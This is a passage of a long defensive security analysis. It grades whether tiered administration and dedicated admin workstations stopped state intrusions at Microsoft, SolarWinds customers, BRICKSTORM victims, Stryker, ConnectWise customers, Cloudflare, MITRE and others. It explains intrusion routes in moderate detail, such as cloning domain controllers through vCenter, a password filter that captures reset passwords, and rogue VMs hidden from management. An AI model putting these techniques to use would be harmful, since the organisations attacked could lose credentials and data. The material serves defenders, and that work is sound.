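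The grade for the forged tokens doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The Board lists several measures that would have prevented or limited the intrusion: replacing keys automatically, raising an alert about old keys, checking that a key matches the type of account, and detecting tokens that Microsoft's own system hadn't issued. None of these concerns where administrators work. As an example of the last measure, Google redesigned its system after the 2009 break-in to record many of its credentials in a database when it issues them, so a forged one matches no record.

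### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test application

The Russian intrusion began in November 2023, five months after the discovery of Storm-0558, and Microsoft detected it on January 12, 2024. Microsoft calls the group responsible Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group started in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own accounts and settings that was not part of production. According to Microsoft (2024), the group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid locking them. It sent the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary users' logins. One account had a password weak enough to guess and no second login factor.

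From there, the group found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Cloud applications can have their own permissions and log on with a stored secret instead of a person's password. The group took over the test application, created several malicious applications, and created a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them. It then used the test application to grant the malicious ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

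The group took emails and attachments from what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate accounts. CyberScoop reported that the accounts belonged to senior leaders and to employees in security, legal and other departments, and that the group seemed at first to be looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

| Step | Did the workstation rule apply? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The group guesses a test account's password | No, because the test tenant was outside production | Partial |
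| The group takes over the test application | No, because an application logs on without a person or a workstation | Partial |
| The group gives its own applications access to mailboxes | It should have, because this is a tier zero action, but the test application could do it without a workstation | Partial |
| The group reads leaders' and security staff's mail | No, because the applications already had permission | Partial |
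| The group uses secrets found in the mail | Unknown, because Microsoft didn't say which systems each secret opened | Unknown |

The case as a whole is partial. An application that can give others access to the company's mailboxes has tier zero power, so the tenant that could control it needed tier zero protection. Microsoft had set out this rule in its 2014 white paper. It could have closed this route by deleting the application, removing its permissions or protecting the test tenant as strictly as the corporate directory.

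Dedicated administrator workstations alone would not have stopped the group, because it never needed an administrator to log on. CISA's testers got into mailboxes at the water organization in much the same way.

A second login factor would probably have blocked the first step. Microsoft says mandatory policy would require one if its staff set up the same tenant now. An ordinary criminal could have carried out that step, which fits Rob Joyce's description of state hackers who look for the few things that fail a security test. The later steps took more skill, because the group had to work out what a forgotten application could do and how to extend its permissions.

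### What the group did with the mail

In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using secrets found in the stolen mail and had entered some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The January statement may have been true when Microsoft made it, since the group could have used the secrets later. In February, the group increased some activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold over January. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers in March, eight weeks after detecting them.

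Customers had emailed some of the secrets to Microsoft, so the group could try them against other organizations. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to federal agencies, warned that the group had also taken agencies' correspondence with Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs changed login details exposed in the theft and that the Peace Corps fixed a weakness after Microsoft warned it. Microsoft said in March that it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised.

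A dedicated workstation without email gives an intruder no mailbox to search, but a password that someone has already emailed to a colleague stays in the colleague's mailbox. Restricting the code repositories to approved machines would be more useful here, because a secret from an executive's inbox would no longer be enough to open them.

### Did the controls hold where they applied?

On one reading of the two cases, the controls worked but Microsoft applied them too narrowly. Both groups got in through places that the workstation rule didn't cover, such as an acquired company's device and a forgotten test tenant. Microsoft found no breach of the perimeter around its signing system in the first case and no compromise of customer-facing systems in the second. In 2021, Storm-0558 had an engineer's corporate login for several months and was searching for information about identity systems. If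 production already required a separate account and workstation, that login alone would not have given the group access to it.

That would be encouraging if there were evidence that either group had tried to enter production and failed. Microsoft hasn't published a record of a refused login or a failed attack on a workstation, so no step in either case qualifies as held. It also lacks the logs to show what Storm-0558 did in 2021. The signing key was a production secret and Storm-0558 obtained it, so some protection around production failed, whether or not the workstations did.

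The less favorable reading is that the controls did not stop the hackers, however well they guarded the routes they covered. Both groups wanted mail and got it through routes the controls left open. Storm-0558 could log in to almost any organization's mail in Microsoft's cloud, which is more than most intruders gain from a domain controller.

This is the right standard for an organization that wants to know whether its secrets are safe from a state, although every security control would fail it if it were applied strictly, because none blocks every route of attack. The favorable reading addresses the narrower question of whether to keep the workstations, and the answer is probably yes. Neither case gives a reason to remove them, and without them production would have been open to the same phishing and token theft as the corporate network.

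The cases don't show that such intrusions are unavoidable, because Microsoft may not have been a careful defender. The Board called its security culture inadequate and found that other large cloud providers had defenses against key theft that Microsoft lacked. A better-run company with the same workstations might have kept both groups out. Still, Microsoft had money, expertise and years of its own guidance, and it overlooked an application that could open its leaders' mail. Most organizations have less of all three and should expect to overlook something similar.

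### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in November 2023, before it detected Midnight Blizzard. The initiative's progress reports cover the weaknesses in both cases. The table gives an earlier figure and the latest one for each measure.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-down devices | 15,000 deployed in three months (September 2024) | 98,000 in total (April 2025) |
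| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million (September 2024) | 6.3 million (April 2025), then another 560,000 (November 2025) |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (September 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
| Phishing-resistant login | 92% of employee accounts (April 2025) | 99.97% of pairs of users and devices (July 2026) |
| Isolation of credentials between environments | About 94% (April 2025) | 98.7% (July 2026) |

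The device counts come from Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push* and Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025), which reports that the 98,000 devices are for access to sensitive production systems. In its November 2025 update, Microsoft said that all production access across its tenants required locked-down devices.

These numbers also cast some doubt on the 2023 description. If Microsoft had to deploy tens of thousands of locked-down devices in 2024 and 2025, either many people had been reaching production from other machines or it was replacing older workstations with better ones. Its reports don't specify which. If people had been using other machines, Microsoft's deployment was partial even inside production when Storm-0558 struck.

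Microsoft also moved 28,000 high-risk users to secure virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's November 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, describes these as locked-down virtual desktops. Like a jump host, a virtual desktop gives little protection if the user connects from a compromised laptop.

**Test environments.** In its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), Microsoft says that removing inactive tenants drastically reduced what attackers could target. It doesn't say how many of the millions of tenants were test environments or had any power over its corporate systems, so the total is weak evidence of how many routes like Midnight Blizzard's it closed. Two other changes are more directly relevant to that route. By November 2025, Microsoft had created a separate group of tenants with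 strict access controls for testing and demonstrations, and had completed 78% of a program to reduce applications' excessive permissions.

The figure for isolated credentials in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) is the closest measure of the remaining risk, because it covers secrets that let an intruder cross from one environment to another. Midnight Blizzard needed only one application to do this. Microsoft doesn't publish the total number of such secrets, but if there were a million, the remaining 1.3% would be 13,000.

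By September 2024, Microsoft had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules and had begun replacing the keys automatically. These devices sign tokens without releasing the key, so a crash dump from the signing server should no longer contain it. The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* says only that these steps address the methods the company "suspects" Storm-0558 used, because it still couldn't identify the actual method. The same report says that a single hardened library checked 90% of the identity tokens for Microsoft's own applications, a share that passed 94% by November. The library addresses the validation error, whose cause is known.

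Microsoft now requires its services to keep security logs for at least two years. When the State Department discovered Storm-0558 in June 2023, two years of logs would have covered the end of the group's 2021 intrusion into the corporate network but not its beginning in April. The Board recommends keeping logs about a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterward.

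The program is unfinished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close to it and twelve with significant progress. In April 2025, the company listed 28 objectives in all.

No state intrusion since then appears to have publicly tested these changes. The nearest case involves Microsoft's customers. In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described how the group Storm-0940 used an AI framework to speed up its attacks. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the group is aligned with China and used stolen credentials belonging to a backup application from the software company ConnectWise to attack organizations worldwide. As with Midnight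 Blizzard, the hackers used an application's permissions in Microsoft's cloud, so a rule about where administrators log on would not have stopped them.

The following month, attackers put malware into Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, and the malware spread to users, according to the German article *Microsofts KI-Framework verteilt Malware* (2026). The attackers are unknown, so the incident can't count as a state operator's success against the new controls.

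## Entry through the systems that manage other systems

Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's mail through a test application that had tier zero privileges but wasn't protected as a tier zero system. Other intruders have found the same weakness in monitoring servers, remote-support services, virtualization software and backup tools. Any system that can copy a tier zero machine, run software on it or reset its passwords is itself tier zero, even if the organization's diagram places it elsewhere.

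### From a monitoring server to the domain controller

Suppose the invented firm has a monitoring server that warns staff when a machine stops responding or runs out of disk space. A small program called an agent runs on every server and reports to it. The agent can also run scripts with full rights over its machine, so staff can fix problems remotely. The firm's diagram puts the monitoring server in tier 1, with the file servers.

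1. The intruder steals the server administrator's login.
2. The intruder logs on to the monitoring server, which the tier rule allows.
3. From there, the intruder orders the agent on the domain controller to run a script.
4. The script copies the Active Directory database, with the hashed password of every account.

The agent was already running on the domain controller, so there was no logon for Windows to refuse. Nobody broke the logon rule, because the server administrator's account never logged on to the domain controller and no domain administrator logged on to a lower-tier machine.

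A firm can find its hidden tier zero systems by listing its domain controllers, then repeatedly adding every system that can control something on the list until there is nothing left to add. The first pass adds the monitoring server, the backup server and the virtualization software. The second adds the computers from which people administer those systems and any vault that stores their passwords. The third adds the service that installs software on those computers. CISA's testers used such a service to reach administrators' workstations in 2022.

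The list extends beyond the firm. If a contractor runs the monitoring server, the contractor's computers belong on the list. So does the company that writes the monitoring software, because the server installs that company's updates.

### Suppliers' updates and remote support

In 2020, Russia's SVR hid a backdoor in updates for Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the updates without knowing about the backdoor, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. About 18,000 organizations installed a compromised update. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the intruders had used the backdoor to break in further.

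Orion often stored privileged logins for the machines it monitored. When the operation came to light in December 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies to treat all of those machines as compromised. In some victims' networks, the intruders moved on to the server that signs employees' logins to cloud services. They stole its signing key, forged login tokens and read email, much as Storm-0558 did three years later with Microsoft's key. Few victims have described how they tiered their networks.

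The US Treasury told Congress in December 2024 that a Chinese state group had broken into its systems through BeyondTrust, which sells remote-support and privileged-access products. The group had stolen a key that secured BeyondTrust's cloud-based support service. With the key, it could override the service's security, connect to Treasury employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. Bloomberg later reported that the group had reached more than 400 computers, including the one used by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen.

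The Treasury case doesn't fit the tier model well. A support tool for ordinary employees belongs in tier 2 with the help desk and the laptops, and even complete tiering allows it to control those laptops. The documents were on the employees' computers, and there is no public evidence that the group reached a domain controller or needed to.

### Copying the domain controller

Many organizations run their domain controllers as virtual machines, with several sharing one physical computer. VMware's vCenter is a common tool for managing them. Whoever controls vCenter can copy a virtual machine, including its disk.

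*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how intruders used this power. Mandiant investigated the intrusions from March 2025 onward, mostly at law firms, technology companies, business outsourcing firms and online software providers. It attributes them to UNC5221 and closely related groups with suspected links to China. The title of *CISA Confirms BRICKSTORM*, a note on the US agency's own analysis, names Chinese actors outright.

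The intruders tended to start with devices at the edge of the network, most of which don't run security software. In at least one case, they got in through an unknown flaw. They probably used malware on these devices to capture administrators' logins, and then used valid logins to enter vCenter. In at least two cases, they copied important Windows servers, such as domain controllers and password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. They could open a copy's disk as a file and extract the Active Directory database.

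Copying a domain controller through vCenter is quick. One vCenter log shows an intruder starting a copy at 3:37 a.m. The copy was ready within five minutes, and the intruder deleted it at 4:05. Volt Typhoon had to log on to a domain controller to get the same database. Such a login could set off an alarm on a tiered network, whereas the copying appeared in vCenter's own logs.

The intruders often used vCenter's built-in administrator account to do the copying. That account exists only inside VMware's software, so Active Directory's rules about where administrators may log on don't cover it. A firm could enforce the tier rule on every Windows account and still leave this one usable from any machine that can connect to vCenter.

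A dedicated workstation would not have protected every password either. At one victim, the intruders added code to vCenter's login page that could read usernames and passwords as administrators entered them. As with the hijacked routers, this kind of theft happens at the far end of the connection rather than on the administrator's computer. Yoder and colleagues recommend a second login factor, which makes a captured password less useful.

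Other investigators found similar intrusions. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* reports evidence that a China-linked group copied domain controllers through vCenter. CISA examined a vCenter server where an infection had gone unnoticed for more than a year and a half, according to *Chinese cyberspies target VMware vSphere for long term persistence*.

After one victim had begun its investigation, the intruders put a new copy of the backdoor on an internal vCenter server and set it to stay inactive until a date months away. An organization that adds vCenter to its tier zero list after a break-in therefore has to rebuild the server as well as restrict access to it.

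### An operations agent run by a contractor

An intrusion that Microsoft described in May 2026 closely matches the chain in the invented firm. An outside IT provider ran the victim's HPE Operations Manager, a central console whose agents monitor servers and run scripts on them. The intruder compromised the provider and used the console to run scripts on several servers, including a domain controller. The product had no flaw, and the scripts looked like routine maintenance.

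Between days 9 and 14, the intruder used the same agent to install a component on the domain controller, where it recorded the password of anyone who signed in. On days 54 and 55, the intruder added a password filter to two domain controllers. Windows passes every new password to such filters in readable form so an organization can reject weak ones, but this filter saved the passwords for the intruder.

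If the victim resets every password during cleanup while the filter is still in place, the intruder receives the new ones. A dedicated workstation doesn't prevent this, because the domain controller handles the new password wherever the user types it.

News reports, such as Expert Insights' *Trusted IT Tools Were All Attackers Needed to Spend Four Months* (2026), emphasized that the intrusion lasted 123 days. Microsoft's responders joined the investigation on day 123, but according to Microsoft's timeline, the intruder had already been detected by then and had returned on days 104 to 106 to restore access. The victim had no detection software on two compromised web servers, so Microsoft couldn't establish how the intruder had planted backdoors there.

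Microsoft doesn't describe the victim's tiers, but it reports that the intruder used a powerful stolen account to open Remote Desktop sessions on both database servers and domain controllers, with some sessions coming from a database server. Complete tiering would have blocked these sessions, so the victim had either partial tiering or none.

Microsoft does not attribute the intrusion to any group or country. The case is good evidence that the route works, but it can't be counted as a state operation.

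The case also weakens the argument that tiers make intruders easier to notice, which assumes that an intruder has to log on somewhere unusual. Scripts run from a trusted console don't require such a login, and the intruder didn't need one for at least the first week. Defenders would have had to check the commands the console was sending to its agents.

### Device management and backup in the cloud

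On March 11, 2026, an attack disrupted the American medical technology company Stryker worldwide. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that intruders got into its internal Microsoft environment and that the attack interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations because personalized implants were delayed.

The intruders apparently did most of the damage with an ordinary management command. They used the wipe function in Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing company computers and phones, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. Stryker's updates don't mention Intune, but a week after the attack CISA (2026) issued an alert, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, urging organizations to secure it. The Record puts the number of devices affected at more than 200,000, while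 a BleepingComputer article reposted by Fixed Intel puts it at nearly 80,000.

The link to Iran is well supported. The US Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry used a website in the name of Handala Hack to claim credit for an attack that day on an American medical technology company. The department doesn't name the company, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the details match the Stryker attack and that authorities have confirmed Handala was behind it.

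It is less clear how the intruders got administrator rights. An unnamed source told BleepingComputer that the intruders compromised one administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's cloud. SecurityWeek mentions some indication that they had obtained logins stolen by malware. Neither report says whether Stryker's administrators used dedicated workstations, so the grade is unknown.

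CISA advises organizations to require approval from a second administrative account before anyone can wipe devices or change important settings. This would stop an intruder with a single stolen account. But an intruder who can create administrator accounts might create the second one, so the organization has to protect account creation just as strictly.

Stryker's separation of its systems limited the damage. Its hospital communication services in Amazon's and Google's clouds kept running because they didn't depend on the Microsoft environment.

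Storm-0940's campaign in October 2026 shows why attackers value a supplier's access. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations without success. More than 151,000 logins failed. The group then used the credentials of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service to reach more than 2,250 customers' tenants.

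The group didn't necessarily take over every tenant it reached, and Microsoft didn't say how many customers it compromised. In some tenants, the group's AI agents added new credentials to applications and changed who held privileged roles. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most of the group's targeting failed, but in several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

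A backup service needs broad access to do its job. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service could reach customers' files, Teams data and directory data, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026). ConnectWise told Jones it had no evidence that anyone had compromised the backup data itself.

### When the protective product is the target

Intruders got into the Treasury through a service from BeyondTrust, which sells products that control privileged access. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders repeatedly used a server administrator's login to reach a machine running Secret Server, Delinea's password vault. Evidence on the machine suggested that they ran a tool to extract and decrypt every password in the vault, which would have spared them from searching for those passwords elsewhere.

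Buying these products is still defensible. Without a vault, administrators keep passwords in scripts, spreadsheets and browsers. The BRICKSTORM intruders also took a login from a script, CISA's testers found passwords in shared folders, and the criminals in the Airbus Protect case found a spreadsheet of passwords. The identity product at the federal agency also hampered CISA's team.

Whether a vault removes more risk than it adds depends largely on where the organization puts it. Suppose a firm has ten stray copies of domain administrators' passwords, and an intruder has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Moving the passwords into a vault and deleting the copies lowers the firm's risk if the intruder's chance of breaking into the vault is below 65%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much even a flawed vault can help.

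That advantage can disappear if the vault is in tier 1, where one server administrator's stolen login may be enough to open it. Microsoft's incident responders often find access-management servers in this position. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise organizations to treat vault servers as tier 0. They also suggest keeping the encryption keys in a security chip, because someone who controls the vault's operating system can often read everything in the vault.

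The same reasoning applies to remote support. If a firm cancels its support service, its administrators may turn to less secure tools. It can instead keep the service off servers and administrators' workstations, so that a stolen supplier key gives access only to ordinary laptops. That would still be a serious problem for a ministry whose ordinary laptops hold sensitive documents.

### What a correct tier zero list would have changed

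The table assumes that each victim had listed every system with power over tier zero and protected it accordingly.

| Case | Grade | What the list would have changed | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Bypassed by the update, then unknown for most victims | Orion would have had fewer powerful logins and no easy path to the login-signing server | The backdoor would still have arrived in a signed update |
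| US Treasury, 2024 | Bypassed | Little, beyond keeping the support service away from administrators' machines | The service could still have controlled employees' workstations |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Unknown for most victims, absent or partial where a server administrator could reach the vault | Only tier zero workstations could have connected to vCenter and the vault | The intruders could have attacked flaws in vCenter itself |
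| Operations agent, 2026 (no known state link) | Absent or partial | The contractor would have needed tier zero workstations, or the domain controllers would have had no agent | An intruder could have taken over the contractor's approved workstation |
| Stryker, 2026 | Unknown | A stolen administrator's password would not have worked from another machine | A disloyal administrator could still have wiped devices unless a second person had to approve |
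| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Partial where the application could change privileged roles, otherwise bypassed | The application could not have changed roles or other applications' credentials | It could still have read the data it backed up |

A correct list of tier-zero systems would probably have helped most against BRICKSTORM. The intruders entered vCenter with valid logins from compromised devices, and restricting access to named workstations would have made those logins useless. Microsoft's 2014 white paper had already covered virtualization software, so a victim that left vCenter out of tier zero had a known gap.

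Closing that gap can be expensive. If one vCenter manages both the domain controllers and 500 ordinary servers, everyone who administers those servers through it needs a tier zero account and workstation. It is often simpler to give the domain controllers their own small set of physical machines and a separate vCenter. The firm can also take the monitoring agent off its domain controllers and watch them with a separate tool. Removing a system's power over tier zero is safer than guarding the system, because attackers who take it over can no longer use it to reach the domain controllers.

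Neither approach deals fully with a signed update from a trusted supplier. If a victim had correctly put its Orion server in tier zero and allowed only two vetted administrators to manage it from dedicated workstations, one of them would still have installed the tainted update, because keeping software current was part of the job. The update would then have run inside tier zero. Its signature was real, and an ordinary customer had no practical way to find the backdoor.

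Waiting before installing updates would not have helped much either. SolarWinds began distributing the tainted versions in March 2020, and nobody exposed them until December. A firm that delayed its updates for nine months would have left known flaws open, which attackers use far more often than tainted updates. RAND's strictest security level, SL5, adds limits on suppliers, but most organizations need outside software.

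A customer can still limit what a tainted update does. The Orion backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet before they could use it, and a monitoring server rarely needs to contact unfamiliar addresses. In June 2021, CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralized the malware. The agency had seen victims with this setup where the backdoor tried to connect and failed, and no further intrusion followed.

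## State intrusions that were contained

Some SolarWinds customers had firewalls that blocked the backdoor's connection, so the state operator had a backdoor inside their networks but could not use it. Victims seldom publish such cases, which is one reason good defenses look weak in the public record. A few organizations have described intrusions in which a state operator apparently never reached the most valuable systems. Most of them wrote the account themselves and had an interest in calling the damage limited, so the most useful details are specific ones, such as which systems the intruder tried and failed to enter.

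### Cloudflare's record of refused attempts

Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, has published the most detailed account. In October 2023, hackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for many organizations, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them but missed one access token and three service accounts, which staff wrongly believed were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes how an intruder used these in November. The company believes the intruder worked for a state but doesn't say which.

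| What the intruder tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Logging in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its dashboard | Refused |
| Entering a cloud environment that powers an app marketplace | Succeeded, but the environment had no access to the global network |
| Reading the internal wiki and bug database | Succeeded, with the token and a service account |
| Installing a remote-control tool on the server that ran them | Succeeded, because the service account had administrator rights |
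| Opening source code | Viewed 120 of 11,904 repositories and copied 76 to the server |
| Reaching a console server in a new data center in São Paulo | Refused |
| Reaching the build, release, alerting and network configuration systems | Refused |

Few other victims have publicly reported blocked attempts like these. Cloudflare's staff found the failed attempts in the company's logs. The security firm CrowdStrike made its own assessment and found no activity that the staff had missed.

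The barrier responsible is harder to identify. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware login keys, enforced with products that Cloudflare sells. They don't mention tiers or dedicated workstations. Hardware keys probably protected employees' accounts, because a thief with only a password can't produce the key, but they didn't protect the service accounts, which belonged to software. In São Paulo, nobody was enforcing an access rule that applied to the console server, so something else kept the intruder out. Cloudflare doesn't specify what it was.

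Monitoring ended the intrusion after the intruder tried to expand a stolen service account's rights. At 15:58 on November 23, after eight days of access to the wiki and bug database, the intruder added the account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Analysts started work at 16:12, on the Thanksgiving holiday, and shut off the account at 16:35. The remote-control tool, installed the day before, had not set off an alert, and it stayed on the server until November 24. The last sign of the intruder came almost 19 hours after the alert. The intruder might have stayed much longer by using only the rights the account already had.

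### Separate networks at TeamViewer and the Dutch defense ministry

TeamViewer, a German company, makes remote-control software for computers, so an intruder who took over its product might reach its customers' machines. TeamViewer (2024) reports that on June 26, 2024, its security staff noticed suspicious activity in an ordinary employee's account. The company attributes the intrusion to Midnight Blizzard, also called APT29, the Russian group that had stolen Microsoft's mail a few months earlier. The intruder copied the staff directory, including names, contact details and encrypted passwords for the office network. TeamViewer and investigators from Microsoft concluded that the intruder had not reached the product systems or customer data.

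TeamViewer credits its separation of the office network, the production systems and the platform that connects customers, each with its own servers, networks and accounts. Separate accounts work much like the tier rule, because a login stolen from the office network can't be used in the other two environments. But TeamViewer doesn't report any attempt to cross between environments, and it doesn't say which computers its administrators used or how the intruder obtained the employee's login.

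The stolen passwords suggest that the office network may have been compromised more seriously than the phrase "standard employee account" implies. In Active Directory, an ordinary user can look up colleagues' names and phone numbers but not their password hashes. If TeamViewer used a normal Active Directory setup, the intruder either gained higher rights or found a copy of the passwords somewhere less protected. TeamViewer also began rebuilding the office network, which would make sense if it no longer trusted its domain controllers. In that case, the separation mattered a great deal because the intruder had already compromised the office's tier zero.

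The Dutch case involved a much smaller network. In 2023, the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) found Chinese malware on an armed forces network used for unclassified research. The network had fewer than 50 users and served joint projects with two research institutes, according to Techzine's *How Chinese cyber spies targeted the Dutch Ministry of Defense*. The hackers entered through a flaw in a Fortinet firewall and installed a remote-access program called COATHANGER. They then explored the network and copied a list of user accounts from its Active Directory server.

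The official explanation for the limited damage is that the network was "segmented from the wider MOD networks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spies Hack Dutch Networks With Novel Coathanger Malware*. The MIVD also called the system "self-contained", according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network*. Neither statement describes how the network's administrators logged on. The hackers stole a list of the accounts in Active Directory, but almost any valid user can retrieve that list, so the theft doesn't show that they controlled the domain.

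Although the intrusion was contained, the ministry re-examined its internal measures to prevent such intrusions as far as possible, the minister wrote in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2024).

### MITRE's two networks

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, suffered a much deeper intrusion. In January 2024, hackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in the Ivanti VPN appliance that guarded its research network. They bypassed multi-factor authentication by taking over the sessions of people who had already logged in. They used a compromised administrator account to move into the VMware software that ran the network's virtual machines. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) matches the hackers to UNC5221, the group that Mandiant links to the BRICKSTORM intrusions.

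The hackers used this position to create their own virtual machines directly on the physical hosts. They did this through an account that comes with VMware, so the machines didn't appear in vCenter's inventory. Each machine had two network connections, one to the internet and one to the core administrative part of the research network. The hackers also edited a startup script so that their machines would come back whenever a host restarted. According to SC Media's *MITRE shares lessons on VMware rogue VMs used in its own cyberattack*, MITRE discovered the intrusion in April. By then the hackers had had access for about three months.

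A hijacked VPN session would have been much less useful if the VMware systems had been reachable only from tier zero workstations. This was a known gap, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, so the controls inside the research network were absent or partial.

MITRE (2024) nevertheless reported no indication that the hackers had affected its core corporate network or its partners' systems. The corporate network therefore probably ran on different hosts under different administrator accounts, though MITRE hasn't confirmed this. If so, the incident strongly supports keeping a risky network's virtualization entirely separate, because the firewalls and logins inside the research network gave little protection once the hackers controlled the virtualization layer beneath them.

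Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the organization had taken every step the vendor and the US government recommended, but that these steps were "clearly not enough". Clancy called for dividing networks into much smaller parts.

### Telephone companies, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, while other American telephone companies were dealing with Salt Typhoon, T-Mobile reported that it had kept similar hackers out. According to T-Mobile's account (Simon, 2024, *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*), the attempts came through the network of another provider connected to its own, and it cut the connection. The company couldn't say for certain who the attackers were, according to The Record's article on the attempts.

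*T-Mobile US*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, quotes the company crediting its layered network design and its monitoring. In an interview with Cybersecurity Dive, Simon, the company's security chief, also credited a recent overhaul of internal security. The interviewer took it as known that the attackers had reached some of T-Mobile's routers, so the network's outer edge probably didn't stop everything. The case adds little to the evidence on state operators because the attacker is unidentified and the company credited several defenses.

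The main case from 2025 and 2026 is in Singapore, where UNC3886, a group linked to China, broke into all four major telephone operators. The group used previously unknown flaws to get past firewalls, then stayed inside using rootkits, malware that hides an intruder from a system's administrators, according to ThaiCERT's *Hacker Group UNC3886 Breaches Four Major Mobile Carriers in Singapore* (2026). The operators noticed the intrusions themselves and told the government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Singapore Takes Down Chinese Hackers Targeting Telco Networks*.

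More than 100 defenders from six agencies then worked with the operators for over eleven months. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* describes their task as limiting the group's movement through the networks. The group once gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. The defenders have since closed the group's entry points and added monitoring to detect attempts to return, according to Computer Weekly. The operators say they also rely on defense in depth, but the published accounts mostly credit the people who hunted the intruders, and few companies could call on 100 government specialists for most of a year.

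### Which barrier did the work

The table leaves out T-Mobile, because nobody has identified the attacker. The grades apply only to tiered administration and dedicated workstations.

| Victim | Time inside before discovery | Published evidence of a failed attempt to go further | Barrier with the best claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Nine days | Several refused attempts | Access controls on individual systems, then an alert | Unknown |
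| TeamViewer | Less than a day, by its own account | None | Separate servers, networks and accounts | Unknown |
| Dutch defense ministry | Not published | None | Separate network | Unknown |
| MITRE | About three months | None | Separate corporate network | Absent or partial in the research network, unknown in the corporate one |
| Singapore's operators | Not published | Critical systems entered but not disrupted | Long joint response | Unknown |

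None of these cases shows that tiering or dedicated workstations stopped the attackers, because no victim has described how its administrators worked. In CISA's tests, too, the controls that stopped particular steps were a second login factor and the fast isolation of workstations, not tiering or dedicated workstations.

Separate environments are the most plausible explanation for containment in three of the five cases. This approach is broader than tiering because it separates whole networks, including their ordinary users. But it still depends on where administrators log on. If one person manages both the office and product environments from the same laptop, an intruder on that laptop can reach both.

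### Did the intruders want what they didn't reach?

A barrier deserves less credit if the intruder didn't want what was behind it. The Cloudflare case has the best evidence that the intruder did. The intruder opened only 36 of more than two million tickets in the bug database, including some about ways to bypass the second login factor and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Nearly all of the 76 copied repositories concerned backups, remote access, identity systems or managing the global network. Cloudflare concluded that the intruder wanted lasting, widespread access to that network, and the failed logins support this conclusion.

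Midnight Blizzard's aim at TeamViewer is less clear. The product would have been a valuable target, since SC Media says TeamViewer has more than 600,000 customers and the same group was behind the SolarWinds backdoor. But the group had also recently gone after mailboxes at Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If it wanted TeamViewer's mail, the office network was the place to look, and keeping the product separate from that network didn't get in its way.

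The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later reported that the same hackers had entered at least 20,000 Fortinet devices within a few months in 2022 and 2023, including 14,000 before Fortinet disclosed the flaw. According to the NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*, they installed lasting malware later, and only on targets they considered relevant. They therefore probably chose the research network deliberately. Rappler's *Chinese spies hacked Dutch defense network last year* notes that the Dutch agencies didn't make clear what information the hackers wanted. They may have wanted the research itself, in which case the separation protected the rest of the ministry from hackers who weren't trying to reach it.

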